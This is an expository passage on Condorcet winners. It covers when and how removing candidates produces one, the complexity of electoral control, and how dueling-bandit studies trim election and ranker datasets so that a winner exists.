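Voters may also rank candidates strategically, so the ballots could show a Condorcet winner when voters' true preferences form a cycle, or the reverse. But cycles are also rare in the survey ratings, which respondents have little reason to misreport because they can't affect the election. Some evidence also suggests that voters seldom act on opportunities to vote strategically. In Alaska's special election, enough Palin supporters ranked Begich second that they could have elected him instead of Peltola by ranking him first. Graham-Squire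 and McCune note that when the same three candidates ran again less than three months later, Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich.

This evidence comes from elections that did not use a Condorcet method, so voters had little to gain from creating a cycle. They might vote differently if a cycle triggered a fallback rule that helped their candidate. Gehrlein found cases in which people had deliberately created cycles for political advantage, and Barbaro and Kurella warn that changing the electoral rules could lead voters to create cycles strategically.

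## Removing candidates until one remaining candidate beats the rest

Removing candidates can always produce a Condorcet winner, because a candidate left alone wins trivially. The important questions are how many candidates can stay and how much power choosing the removals gives to whoever makes that choice.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) notes that a Condorcet winner in the full list remains one in every smaller list that includes them. Removing other candidates doesn't change the winner's head-to-head counts against those who remain.

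### The largest list with a winner

To make a candidate the Condorcet winner, we keep that candidate and everyone they beat, and remove everyone else. No larger list works for that candidate, because everyone removed beats or ties with them. We therefore get the largest list with a Condorcet winner by choosing the candidate who beats the most rivals, who is the winner under Copeland's method.

Without ties, each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m candidates produces one win. The average is therefore (m − 1)/2 wins per candidate, and at least one candidate has that many or more. Keeping that candidate and every rival it beats leaves at least (m + 1)/2 candidates, rounded up. With 14 candidates there are 91 wins, or 6.5 each on average, so some candidate beats at least seven rivals and at least eight candidates can stay.

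In some elections, no more than this minimum can remain. For example, 13 candidates could sit in a circle, with each of 13 voters ranking a different candidate first and the others clockwise from there. If Y sits d seats clockwise from X, only the d voters whose first choice comes after X, up to and including Y, rank Y above X. X therefore gets 13 − d votes to Y's d, so X beats the next six candidates clockwise and loses to the other six. Since every candidate beats only six others, no list of more than seven has a winner.

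With ties, the number of candidates that can stay may fall below the bound. With 14 candidates and 14 voters in the same arrangement, each candidate still beats the next six but ties 7–7 with the one opposite, so the largest list with a winner has seven members instead of eight. A 15th voter, whatever their ranking, breaks all seven ties and reverses no other result, since the narrowest of the other wins is 8–6. Seven candidates then have seven wins each, so eight candidates can stay.

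If t of the pairs among m candidates tie, the other m(m − 1)/2 − t pairs each have a winner. Dividing that number by m, rounding up and adding one gives the guaranteed list size. In the worst case, every pair ties and the guaranteed size is one. This happens when there are two voters with opposite rankings, so no list of two or more candidates has a Condorcet winner.

### Which candidates have to go

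Removing the weakest candidates first doesn't help. In the 2021 Minneapolis council election, removing the two weakest of the five candidates does not break the cycle among Arab, Gordon and Worlobah. Removing only Worlobah, who beat Arab, makes Arab the Condorcet winner among the remaining four. For five candidates, the bound guarantees a list of only three with a Condorcet winner.

If the full list of candidates has no Condorcet winner, creating one requires removing at least one member of the Smith set. No member of the set beats all the other members, and every candidate outside it loses to every member.

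A member of the Smith set wins once the other members who beat or tie with them are removed. Making an outsider win requires removing the entire Smith set, along with any other outsiders that candidate doesn't beat. The candidate with the most wins is always in the Smith set, because each member beats every outsider, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders. Keeping the largest possible list with a Condorcet winner therefore never requires removing anyone outside the Smith set.

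This often means removing far fewer than half the candidates. In a Smith set of s candidates with no ties, some candidate loses to at most (s − 1)/2 of the others, rounded down. If the set has three members, removing one candidate is enough, so a field of 14 can keep 13.

### Choosing the winner by choosing whom to remove

Suppose B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. As in the earlier three-voter cycle, any of the three can win, depending on which candidate is removed. A wins if B is removed, B wins if C is removed, and C wins if A is removed.

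Oakland's school board election had this cycle, with Hutchinson as A, Manigo as B and Resnick as C. Hutchinson won because Manigo was narrowly eliminated first. If Hutchinson had been eliminated instead, Resnick would have beaten Manigo. Even a rule of removing as few candidates as possible wouldn't determine the winner, since each of the three possible removals takes out one candidate.

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied how a chair who knows every voter's ranking could try to make a favourite win by changing the list of candidates, the list of voters or the order of the contests. One of their questions was whether the chair could succeed by removing at most k candidates.

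Under Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner or nobody, it is easy to compute whether the chair can make a favourite candidate win by removing at most k others. The chair counts the candidates who beat or tie with the favourite, and removes them if there are no more than k. Each removal eliminates one opponent without changing the other pairwise contests. Under plurality rule the same question is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Removing a candidate passes their first-place votes to other candidates, possibly including the favourite's main rivals, so the chair has to consider removals in combination.

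*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added the opposite aim, where the chair wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. The combined results for Condorcet voting, including the earlier ones, are as follows.

| What the chair does | Make a chosen candidate win | Stop a chosen candidate from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Removes candidates | Easy | Impossible |
| Adds candidates | Impossible | Easy |
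| Splits the candidates between two rounds | Easy | Impossible |
| Removes voters | Hard | Easy |
| Adds voters | Hard | Easy |

"Impossible" in the first row means that the chair can't make a Condorcet winner lose by removing other candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues don't let the chair remove the disliked candidate, since that would make the task trivial. In the 21-voter election, for example, C is the Condorcet winner, but a chair who kept C off the ballot would make B the winner.

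The chair can also change the winner without disqualifying anyone, by choosing the order of the contests. Even a candidate who loses to every other candidate can win, because nobody advances from a first round that has no Condorcet winner. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, loses to A, B and C. If the chair puts those three in the first round, their cycle eliminates all of them, and D wins unopposed.

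The main assumption is that the chair knows the ballots. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give the example of a university department that has discussed an issue so often that everyone knows everyone else's position. In a public election the candidate list closes before anyone votes, so a chair would have to rely on polls, and in a cycle as close as Oakland's, polls could easily lead the chair to remove the wrong candidate. Someone who picks the list after the count does not have this problem.

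### Lists that survive further withdrawals

A shortened list that has a Condorcet winner may have none once that candidate withdraws. For example, suppose seven candidates, numbered 0 to 6, are arranged in a circle, and each beats the candidates one, two and four places ahead. Candidate 0 beats 1, 2 and 4, so candidate 0 is the Condorcet winner when the list is cut to those four. If candidate 0 then withdraws, there is no winner, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. The same is true of any other candidate and the three that candidate beats.

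Three voters are enough to produce such an election. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) reports an exhaustive computer check showing that three rankings can produce every tie-free set of pairwise results among seven candidates, and that five rankings can do so among nine.

A stronger requirement is that every subset of the remaining candidates also has a Condorcet winner. This means there can be no ties or cycles between them, and if there are no ties, checking for cycles of three is enough. The pairwise results then rank the candidates consistently, so if the winner withdraws, the second-ranked candidate becomes the Condorcet winner.

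We can always build such a list by repeated halving. We first pick a candidate who beats at least half of their rivals, and keep only the rivals they beat. We then repeat this among those who remain. Starting from 14 candidates, the first pick leaves at least seven, the second at least three and the third at least one, so the list has at least four members. With m candidates, halving guarantees at least 1 + ⌊log₂ m⌋ members, where the brackets mean rounding down.

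The true guarantee is slightly better. In *Tighter Bounds on Directed Ramsey Number R(7)*, Neiman, Mackey and Heule (2020) list how many candidates are needed to guarantee a cycle-free subset of a given size when there are no ties. They used software for solving logic problems to narrow the range of possible values for a subset of seven.

| Size of cycle-free list | Candidates needed for halving to guarantee it | Candidates actually needed |
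|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 32 | 28 |
| 7 | 64 | Between 34 and 47 |

Fourteen candidates therefore guarantee a cycle-free list of five, compared with eight for a list of five that only needs a winner. *On the dichromatic number of surfaces* (Aboulker, Havet and colleagues, 2021) reports that with 13 candidates, only one pattern of results has no cycle-free list of five. In that pattern, every candidate beats exactly six others, as in the 13-candidate circle.

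As the number of candidates grows, requiring a list without cycles quickly becomes much more restrictive than requiring a Condorcet winner. With 1,000 candidates and no ties, some list of at least 501 has a Condorcet winner, but halving guarantees a cycle-free list of only ten. *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments* (Milans, Schreiber and West, 2011) cites a proof by Paul Erdős and Leo Moser that, in almost every pattern of results among m candidates, no cycle-free list has more than 2⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 members, or 19 when m is 1,000.

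Elections with few voters allow longer lists. Milans and colleagues prove that with three voters and m candidates, there is always a cycle-free list of at least √m candidates. Any two voters rank some set of at least √m candidates in either the same order or opposite orders. If the orders are the same, the two voters form a majority in every contest among those candidates. If the orders are opposite, their votes cancel and the third voter decides every contest. With 100 candidates, this guarantees a list of ten, while halving guarantees seven.

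The advantage soon disappears as the number of voters grows. For 21 voters, the general guarantee of Milans and colleagues is m raised to the power 1/59,049. *On Ramsey Properties of k-Majority Tournaments* (Shapira and Yuster, 2026) raises the exponent to about 1/20, but even that beats halving only when there are more than 10⁴⁰ candidates.

These guarantees cover the worst case. Cycles are rare in public elections, so lists there should usually be much longer. But for random rankings (impartial culture) with very many voters, Shapira and Yuster cite a result by Elchanan Mossel that the chance that all m candidates form a list without cycles shrinks roughly like e^(−m^(5/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, which is far faster than the 1/m decline in the chance of a Condorcet winner.

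Finding the longest cycle-free list is also harder than finding the longest list with a winner, which only requires counting wins. Finding the fewest candidates to remove to break every cycle is NP-hard. A crude method is to find a cycle of three, remove all three candidates and repeat until no cycles remain. At least one candidate in each cycle must be removed, so this method removes at most three times as many as necessary. *A 7/3-Approximation for Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (Mnich, Vassilevska Williams and Végh, 2015) reduces this factor to 7/3, from a previous best of 5/2. If the Unique Games conjecture, a well-known unproved assumption about hard problems, is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below 2. This difficulty matters little for an ordinary ballot, since 14 candidates have only 16,384 subsets and a computer can check them all.

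### Removing candidates until preferences are single-peaked

A stricter option is to remove candidates until the remaining preferences are single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd, every subset of the remaining candidates then has a Condorcet winner, however many voters hold each ranking. A list that is only free of cycles lacks this guarantee, because a few extra ballots could reverse a close contest and create a cycle.

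A drawback of requiring single-peaked preferences is that individual ballots can force the removal of a candidate even when the majority results contain no cycle. In Saari's 81-voter example, A beats B and C, and B beats C 69–12. But each candidate is some voter's last choice, so making the preferences single-peaked would require removing one of them.

Finding the fewest candidates to remove is computationally manageable. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to n·m⁶, for n voters and m candidates. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, reports a method whose running time grows as n·m³. With 14 candidates, the first expression is 2,744 times the second.

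Finding the fewest voters to remove to make the ballots single-peaked is NP-complete. Finding the fewest candidates to remove to reach value restriction is also NP-complete, even though value restriction is weaker than single-peakedness and so never requires more removals. An algorithm for single-peakedness can use the fact that any candidate a voter ranks last must be at one end of the line.

Real ballots are a bigger obstacle than computing time. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (2013) searched two sets of election data for the left-to-right order of candidates that fitted the most voters. The best order fitted fewer than 2.9% of voters in one set and fewer than 0.4% in the other. Relaxing the requirements, for instance by ignoring a few misplaced candidates on each ballot, raised these shares to only about 50% and 25%. The ignored candidates also differed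 from ballot to ballot, so this did not produce one shortened list for all voters.

In a large electorate, requiring single-peaked preferences may leave only two candidates. Any three candidates must include one whom no voter ranks last among them, but with thousands of voters, each of the three is nearly always ranked last by at least one voter. According to the survey, removing even a few candidates can discard a lot of information about voters' preferences. Breaking the majority cycles directly usually keeps far more candidates.

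### When ballots are partial

If voters leave some preferences unstated, we may want a list of candidates whose winner is certain however those gaps are filled. We then keep an arrow from X to Y in the majority graph only if more than half of all voters certainly prefer X to Y. A candidate with an arrow to everyone else on a list is that list's necessary Condorcet winner.

The largest list still consists of a candidate with certain majorities over the most rivals, plus those rivals. That candidate remains a necessary winner if any of the rivals are removed. But the list is no longer guaranteed to include about half the candidates, because a pair that could still go either way has the same effect as a tie. If only p pairs among m candidates have a certain majority, the guaranteed size is p/m, rounded up, plus one. With 14 candidates and certain majorities in 40 of the 91 pairs, the guaranteed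 size is four, compared with eight if all 91 pairs had certain majorities.

In the 100-voter example, B is certain to have a majority over A, and A is certain to have one over C, but either B or C could win the contest between them. Removing C makes B a necessary winner, and removing B makes A a necessary winner. Removing A leaves no necessary winner. Whoever chooses which candidate to remove can therefore decide whether A or B wins, without guessing the rankings that voters left out.

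Certain preferences must be worked out before any candidate is removed. If a ballot records only that A is better than X and X is better than Y, the voter must prefer A to Y, but deleting X first would lose that information. Ballots that list only removed candidates must also stay in the total. After A is removed, the 45 ballots that list only A are blank, but B still needs 51 certain votes against C and has 30.

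Majorities that are certain despite incomplete ballots can be rare when many candidates stand. PrefLib's *Irish Election Data* (2013) includes 64,081 ballots from Meath in 2002, which list an average of 4.65 of the 14 candidates. To be certain of a majority against anyone, a candidate must appear on more than half the ballots, and at that average no more than nine can. At least five therefore couldn't be the necessary winner of any list with more than one name. If only stated preferences count and there are no ties, eight candidates could stay on a list with a Condorcet winner.

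If no candidate is certain to win a majority against another, only a list of one candidate is guaranteed a winner. Suppose 40 voters name only A, 35 name only B and 25 name only C. No candidate is certain to have the support of more than half the voters against any other, so no list of two or three has a necessary winner.

### Shortlisting by first choices

Organisers often shorten a list by keeping the candidates with the most first choices, which can remove a Condorcet winner. In the 21-voter election, a shortlist of two made this way drops C, the Condorcet winner, and keeps A, who loses to every other candidate head-to-head.

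*The Australian Vote* (2025) gives an example with four candidates and 90 voters, in which the Condorcet winner has 19 first choices and ranked-choice voting eliminates that candidate first. In Burlington, too, shortlisting the two candidates with the most first choices would have left out Montroll, the Condorcet winner.

A longer shortlist is no guarantee either. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank the candidates as follows.

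| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > D > B > C |
| 2 | B > D > C > A |
| 3 | C > D > A > B |

D beats each of the others by two groups to one but has no first choices. Keeping the top three by first choices removes D and leaves A, B and C in a cycle, so the shortlist has no Condorcet winner even though the full field had one. This can happen with any number of candidates. If ten equal groups each put a different candidate first and D second, D beats every rival with 90% of the vote, but a shortlist of ten still excludes D.

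A safer way to shorten the list is to remove everyone with a below-average Borda score. This never removes a Condorcet winner, who always scores more than half the maximum, and half the maximum is the average score. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* analyses a method that repeats this step until it can't remove anyone else. In the 21-voter election, B scores 44, C 38, A 24 and D 20, and the average is 31.5. The first round removes A and D, and C then beats B 11–10.

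The average score is also the highest safe cut-off for a rule that uses only Borda scores. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* proves that any candidate with an above-average score could be the Condorcet winner in some election with the same pattern of scores, so a higher cut-off would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner.

This method keeps an existing Condorcet winner but doesn't always create one. In the three-voter cycle, A, B and C all have the average score, so it removes nobody.

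## How research datasets are cut down to contain a Condorcet winner

Researchers sometimes remove candidates from real election ballots so that those left include a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other one head-to-head. They use the reduced ballots to test learning algorithms, many of which assume that such a winner exists. This is a reasonable way to check how well an algorithm works when the assumption holds, but it leaves out the cases in which the algorithm may fail.

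### The dueling bandit problem

In the dueling bandit problem, an algorithm looks for the best of K options by comparing two at a time. Option i beats option j with a fixed probability, which the algorithm has to estimate from repeated comparisons. Here a Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others with probability above 1/2.

Search engines are the standard example. A company may have several rankers, which are programs that order web pages for a query. To compare two rankers, it merges their results into one list, shows the list to a user and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the clicked page. One user's clicks are weak evidence, but over many searches the better ranker wins more of these comparisons.

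Users get worse results whenever a comparison involves a poor ranker, and researchers measure this loss as regret. If the Condorcet winner beats ranker i with probability 1/2 + Δᵢ and ranker j with probability 1/2 + Δⱼ, comparing i with j adds (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/2 to the regret. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives win rates for six rankers from the search engine of ArXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers. The best ranker beats the second 55% of the time and the fifth 61% of the time, so comparing the second with the fifth adds (0.05 + 0.11)/2 = 0.08. Comparing the best ranker with itself adds nothing, so regret stops growing once an algorithm makes only that comparison.

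### Why algorithms assume a winner

Early algorithms assumed that the options had a complete order from best to worst, and some also restricted how win probabilities could vary along it. Real data often violate these conditions. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan's *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) therefore assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. This condition is much weaker because the other options can still form cycles.

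The assumption also saves comparisons. To rule out an option, an algorithm only has to establish that it loses to one other. Komiyama and colleagues prove that over T rounds this takes about ln T / d comparisons in the long run, where

d = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

and p is the option's chance of beating its opponent. Over a million rounds, that is about 2,800 comparisons for an option that wins 45% of the time and 570 for one that wins 39%. A Condorcet winner can serve as the opponent for every other option. An algorithm that has found the winner among 136 options can therefore concentrate on 135 pairs instead of all 9,180.

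Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) assume a Condorcet winner in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, as they note most existing work does. They show that the winner isn't always the best opponent for ruling out an option. In an artificial example from Komiyama and colleagues, the winner beats three other options 60% of the time, while each of those three loses to one of the others 90% of the time. Ruling out one of the three takes about 690 comparisons against the winner, but 38 against the option that beats it 90% of the time.

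Regret is usually measured against the Condorcet winner, so the usual definition can't be applied when there is none. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, warn that an algorithm may then reach no decision even after many comparisons. They tested RUCB, an algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner, on a set of five rankers without one. They measured regret against the rankers with the most head-to-head wins, and RUCB's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of comparisons.

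RUCB keeps a shortlist of options that might still beat all the others. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every option loses to at least one other. Once RUCB has detected a loss for every option, the shortlist is empty, and RUCB picks the first option in the next comparison at random. It can therefore keep choosing poor options indefinitely.

Other algorithms fail less visibly, such as the one by Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, which permanently eliminates an option once there is enough evidence that it loses to another. In Oakland's cycle, Resnick's win over Manigo was the most lopsided, so such an algorithm would probably eliminate Manigo first. Hutchinson would then beat Resnick and appear to be the winner, despite having lost to Manigo. In effect, the algorithm would have shortened the list until one remaining candidate beat the rest.

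### From ballots to win rates

To test an algorithm on an election, researchers turn the ballots into a win rate for each pair of candidates. Whenever the algorithm compares two candidates, a computer picks the winner at random according to that pair's win rate.

If W voters prefer X to Y and L prefer Y to X, the natural win rate for X is W/(W + L). This leaves out voters who state no preference, which makes close contests look more decisive. In the earlier 100-voter example, B beats C 30–25 under the bottom reading, which ranks unlisted candidates last, so B's win rate is 54.5%. If the other 45 voters counted half for each candidate, it would be 52.5%. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the win rate's distance from 50%, so detecting B's lead would take about 3.3 times as many comparisons at 52.5% as at 54.5%.

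How unlisted candidates are treated matters even more. With 14 candidates, a ballot that lists five gives 10 pairwise comparisons if only listed candidates count, but 55 if listed candidates rank above unlisted ones. As the 100-voter example showed, this choice can determine whether a Condorcet winner exists.

### The Irish elections

In 2002 Ireland tried electronic voting in three constituencies: Meath, Dublin North and Dublin West. PrefLib distributes the ballots from all three. Meath had 64,081 ballots and 14 candidates, Dublin North had 43,942 ballots and 12 candidates, and Dublin West had 29,988 ballots and nine candidates.

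*Choice Bandits* (Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, 2020) used two reduced versions of these data, and Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan later used versions of the same sizes. *Multi-Player Approaches for Dueling Bandits* (Raveh, Honda and Sugiyama, 2025) introduced a third version.

| Dataset | Original candidates | Candidates kept | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish-Meath | 14 | 12 | So that a winner exists |
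| Irish-Dublin | 9 | 8 | So that a winner exists |
| Meath, version by Raveh and colleagues | 14 | 10 | The "most preferred" |

The "Irish-Dublin" dataset starts from 29,988 ballots and nine candidates, which are the figures for Dublin West rather than Dublin North. The researchers therefore removed only one candidate, not the four they would have removed from Dublin North.

*Choice Bandits* deals with users who choose from sets of several options as well as from pairs, so it requires a generalized Condorcet winner. This is stricter than requiring an ordinary Condorcet winner, because people must choose the option more often than any other from every set containing it, not only from every pair.

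An election can have an ordinary Condorcet winner without having a generalized one. In the 21-voter election, C is the Condorcet winner but has fewer first choices than A or B, so C is not a generalized winner. Removing A makes C a generalized winner, because C then gets 11 of the 21 first choices to B's 10 and still beats both B and D head to head.

The researchers may therefore have removed candidates from Meath and Dublin West even though the full lists already had ordinary Condorcet winners. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan needed only an ordinary winner, but they followed the earlier selection and said this was to ensure that one existed.

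Neither paper's description of the data identifies the removed candidates or reports whether the full lists had a Condorcet winner. The full Meath list would lack one only if at least one of the two removed candidates beat or tied with the winner among the other 12. That would be unusual, since about 99% of public elections with ranked ballots have a Condorcet winner. The ballots are public, so anyone could check by comparing all 91 pairs of candidates in Meath and all 36 in Dublin West.

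Raveh and colleagues keep the ten "most preferred" candidates, which could mean those with the most first choices, the most appearances on ballots or the most head-to-head wins. These measures can produce different lists, and a shortlist based on first choices can exclude a Condorcet winner. Raveh and colleagues note that the earlier batched-algorithm study also used the Meath data, but its version has 12 candidates (66 pairs) rather than 10 (45 pairs), so regret figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

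### Popular sushi

Another common test uses a survey of 5,000 people in Japan about 100 types of sushi. Each person ranked only ten types, so on average about 45 people compared any given pair, which is too few to measure close preferences reliably.

Komiyama and colleagues kept the 16 most popular types of sushi. The Condorcet winner among them is chu-toro, a moderately fatty tuna. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan also used the top 16, while Raveh and colleagues used a related dataset with ten types. *Choice Bandits* also uses 16 types, but selects them so that a generalized winner exists.

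Choosing by popularity is easier to defend because popular types have more data and the rule doesn't depend on who wins. But this holds only if researchers fix the number of types before checking for a winner. If they tried 20 types, found a cycle and then tried 16, they would be choosing the subset because it has a winner.

### Search rankers and discarded draws

Researchers often use a Microsoft search engine dataset with 136 rankers, each based on a single feature of web pages, such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it. Komiyama and colleagues drew 16 or 64 rankers at random and discarded any draw without a Condorcet winner. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan drew 30 from the same dataset and another 30 from a Yahoo dataset with 700 rankers, making sure each set had a Condorcet winner.

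Rejection sampling means drawing at random and discarding results that fail a condition. Its effect depends on how many draws fail. Komiyama and colleagues put the chance that a draw has a Condorcet winner at more than 90%, based on an earlier experiment by other researchers. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) repeated that experiment in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* with a different model of user clicks, and found that the chance fell rapidly as they added rankers.

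The datasets record how relevant each page is to a query, but not what users would click on, so researchers simulate clicks with one of three models. Zoghi and colleagues report whether the full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner under each model.

| Click model | Simulated user | Winner among all 136 rankers? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Examines every result | Yes |
| Navigational | Looks for one particular page | Yes |
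| Informational | Researches a broad topic and often continues after finding a good page | No |

There is only one way to draw all 136 rankers, so at that size the share of draws with a winner must be 100% under the first two models and 0% under the third. The two findings are compatible because they describe different simulated users.

The 90% figure may not apply exactly to the tests by Komiyama and colleagues because, according to Dudík and colleagues, the earlier experiment used the perfect model and Komiyama and colleagues used the navigational one. Dudík and colleagues consider the informational model more realistic than the perfect one, and conclude that assuming a Condorcet winner exists is too unreliable to be practical.

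It is less clear why the informational model produces so many cycles. Each query acts somewhat like a voter, because some rankers do better on it than others, so conflicts between queries can create a cycle just as conflicts between voters can. Zoghi and colleagues suggest that informational users look further down the list than navigational users and so encounter more of these conflicts. But this can't be the whole explanation, since perfect users examine every result and the full set still has a winner under that model. How users click on the results they examine probably matters too.

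Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Zoghi and colleagues simulated 400,000 comparisons for each pair of rankers, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. An error of that size could reverse the result for a pair that was almost exactly tied, but not for most others. They also checked 10,000 random sets of each size.

### What selection does to the results

A test that discards draws without a Condorcet winner measures performance only on the draws it keeps. Suppose an algorithm finds the winner in 98% of the kept draws and fails on all the discarded ones. The published success rate would be 98%, but the algorithm would succeed in 88% of all draws if 90% of them have a winner, and in only 29% if 30% do.

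The kept draws may also be easier, because discarding cyclic profiles can remove cases in which wins are narrower and harder to detect. For example, in the 204 profiles of three voters and three candidates that have a Condorcet winner, that candidate gets an average of 76% of the votes in its contests. In the 12 cyclic profiles, the winner of each contest gets only 67%. This need not be true of real rankers, since cycles can consist of large majorities.

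Selection can also hide much of one algorithm's advantage over another. Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with their own algorithm, CCB, which doesn't assume a Condorcet winner. On rankers chosen to include a Condorcet winner, CCB did only slightly better. On the five rankers without one, CCB had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested, while RUCB's regret kept growing.

The second test was selective too, because Zoghi and colleagues deliberately chose five rankers with no Condorcet winner. It shows that RUCB can fail badly, but not how often it would fail in practice.

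A test of a theorem that assumes a Condorcet winner should use data that have one. Without a winner, researchers would have to choose another definition of the best option, and algorithms with different targets would be hard to compare. Komiyama and colleagues describe the share of draws they excluded as relatively small. The sushi and search data are still a useful test because they have no complete order, so they violate the stronger assumption behind some earlier algorithms.

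These arguments support conclusions about problems that have a winner. Komiyama and colleagues found that one version of their algorithm had less than half the regret of RUCB on every dataset except the artificial cyclic one. This is good evidence about which algorithm to use when a winner exists, but it doesn't show that a company can safely use either without checking that there is one. Zoghi and colleagues point out that each comparison of search rankers can be a costly experiment on real users, so a method that might never reach a decision is a serious risk. Researchers could make their results easier to apply by reporting how many draws they discarded and testing some of those draws separately.

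### Methods that need no Condorcet winner

Researchers can instead look for a Copeland winner, an option with the most head-to-head wins, because at least one always exists. Zoghi and colleagues define the regret of comparing two options by how far the share of rivals each one beats falls below the highest share any option achieves.

The CCB algorithm keeps a range of plausible win rates for each pair. It picks an option that could still beat the most rivals, then compares it with an opponent it might not beat. If the option loses often enough, CCB stops treating it as a possible winner. A companion algorithm, SCB, estimates how many rivals an option beats by testing it against random opponents.

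If there are few Copeland winners and each loses only a few contests, CCB's regret grows at most in proportion to K² + K log T, where K is the number of options and T the number of comparisons. SCB's bound is proportional to K log K log T. Both bounds assume that no pair is tied. CCB works better with few options, because SCB can waste comparisons on close contests between poor options. In a simulation with 500 options, SCB had much lower regret. For long experiments, these bounds are close to those of algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner, so dropping that assumption need not add much regret.

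A drawback of Copeland winners is that adding a copy of an existing option can change the result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win. If we add an exact copy of A, then C beats both versions of A and becomes the only Copeland winner. This could easily happen with search engines, since a large collection of rankers may include several that are nearly identical.

Dudík and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing options at random. They define a von Neumann winner as a set of probabilities for choosing an option such that the chosen option has at least a 50% chance of beating any given rival. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, guarantees that one exists. In a cycle among A, B and C with equally large majorities, each option gets a probability of one third. Adding a copy of A doesn't change the probabilities for B and C, because the two versions of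 A can share A's third.

In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the contest between the other two, so unequal margins produce unequal probabilities. In Oakland, if margins are measured as shares of the voters who ranked at least one of the two candidates, the probabilities are 66% for Hutchinson, 28% for Manigo and 6% for Resnick. Hutchinson has the highest probability because Resnick's win over Manigo was the largest of the three.

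A lottery like this would be controversial for a school board seat, but a search engine can easily switch between rankers from one query to the next, and would usually need only a few. Dudík and colleagues drew more than a million sets of rankers from the Microsoft data. No von Neumann winner gave a positive probability to more than five rankers, and the vast majority gave it to only one or three.

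## Sets of candidates that no outsider beats

When no candidate beats all the others, a von Neumann winner spreads the choice over several candidates by lottery. Another response is to choose a small fixed set. *Condorcet Winning Sets* (Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, 2015) studied one kind. A set is a Condorcet winning set if, for each candidate outside it, fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to every member. However many candidates and voters there are, there is always such a set with at most five members. Some elections need three members, and as of October 2026 nobody knew whether any election needs four.

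Elkind and colleagues give the example of a department choosing a time for its research seminar. If every slot clashes with somebody's teaching, the department can alternate between two slots so that everyone can attend some seminars. Each person judges the pair by the better slot. A Condorcet winning set applies the same idea to rankings, so a voter sides with the set against an outsider if they prefer at least one of its members to that outsider.

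Suppose three voters rank four candidates A > B > C > D, C > D > A > B and D > A > B > C. To test whether A and C form a Condorcet winning set, we can replace each voter's favourite of the two with a merged candidate, M, and delete the other. The ballots become M > B > D, M > D > B and D > M > B. M beats B 3–0 and D 2–1, so M is the Condorcet winner and A and C form a Condorcet winning set. A and B do not form one, because the second and third voters prefer D to both.

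A winning set still wins if more candidates are added to it, so the important number is the size of the smallest winning set, called the Condorcet dimension of the election. The dimension is 1 if there is a Condorcet winner, and it is 2 in this example.

### Winning sets and dominating sets

In graph theory, a dominating set has at least one member who beats each outsider head to head, though different members may beat different outsiders. (Berchenko and Liu's "dominating sets", used earlier to define the Smith set, are stricter, because every member must beat every outsider.) Every dominating set is a Condorcet winning set, since a majority who prefer one particular member to an outsider also prefer some member to that outsider. A Condorcet winning set need not be a dominating set, because the voters in the majority can prefer different members to the outsider.

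A Condorcet winning set can leave out the Condorcet winner. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two voters rank A > C > B, two rank B > C > A and one ranks C > A > B. C beats both A and B 3–2, so C is the Condorcet winner. But only one of the five voters prefers C to both A and B, so A and B form a Condorcet winning set.

The difference also affects how many members a set needs. In the earlier seven-candidate circle, each candidate beats those one, two and four places ahead. For every pair of candidates, some third candidate beats both, so a dominating set needs at least three members. But three voters can produce these results, and with three voters the first choices of any two always form a winning set, because only the remaining voter could prefer an outsider to every member of the set.

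Pairwise counts are enough to find a dominating set but not a Condorcet winning set. Elkind and colleagues compare two elections with three voters each.

| Voter | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D | A > C > D > B |
| 2 | C > D > B > A | B > C > D > A |
| 3 | D > A > B > C | D > A > B > C |

The two elections have the same head-to-head results, including the margins. Two voters prefer D to both A and B in the first election, but only one does in the second, so A and B form a winning set only in the second. Finding winning sets therefore requires the ballots themselves.

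The smallest dominating set can be arbitrarily large. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reports that its size is bounded if some member needs only slightly less than half the vote against each outsider, but the known bounds are very large. For a threshold of 49%, the best bound the paper cites is 3,927 members.

### Building a set by repeated halving

Suppose the number of voters is odd, so that there are no ties. Some candidate then beats at least half of their rivals. We put that candidate in the set, discard everyone they beat, and repeat with those who remain. When nobody remains, every outsider has lost to some member, so the set is a dominating set and therefore a Condorcet winning set.

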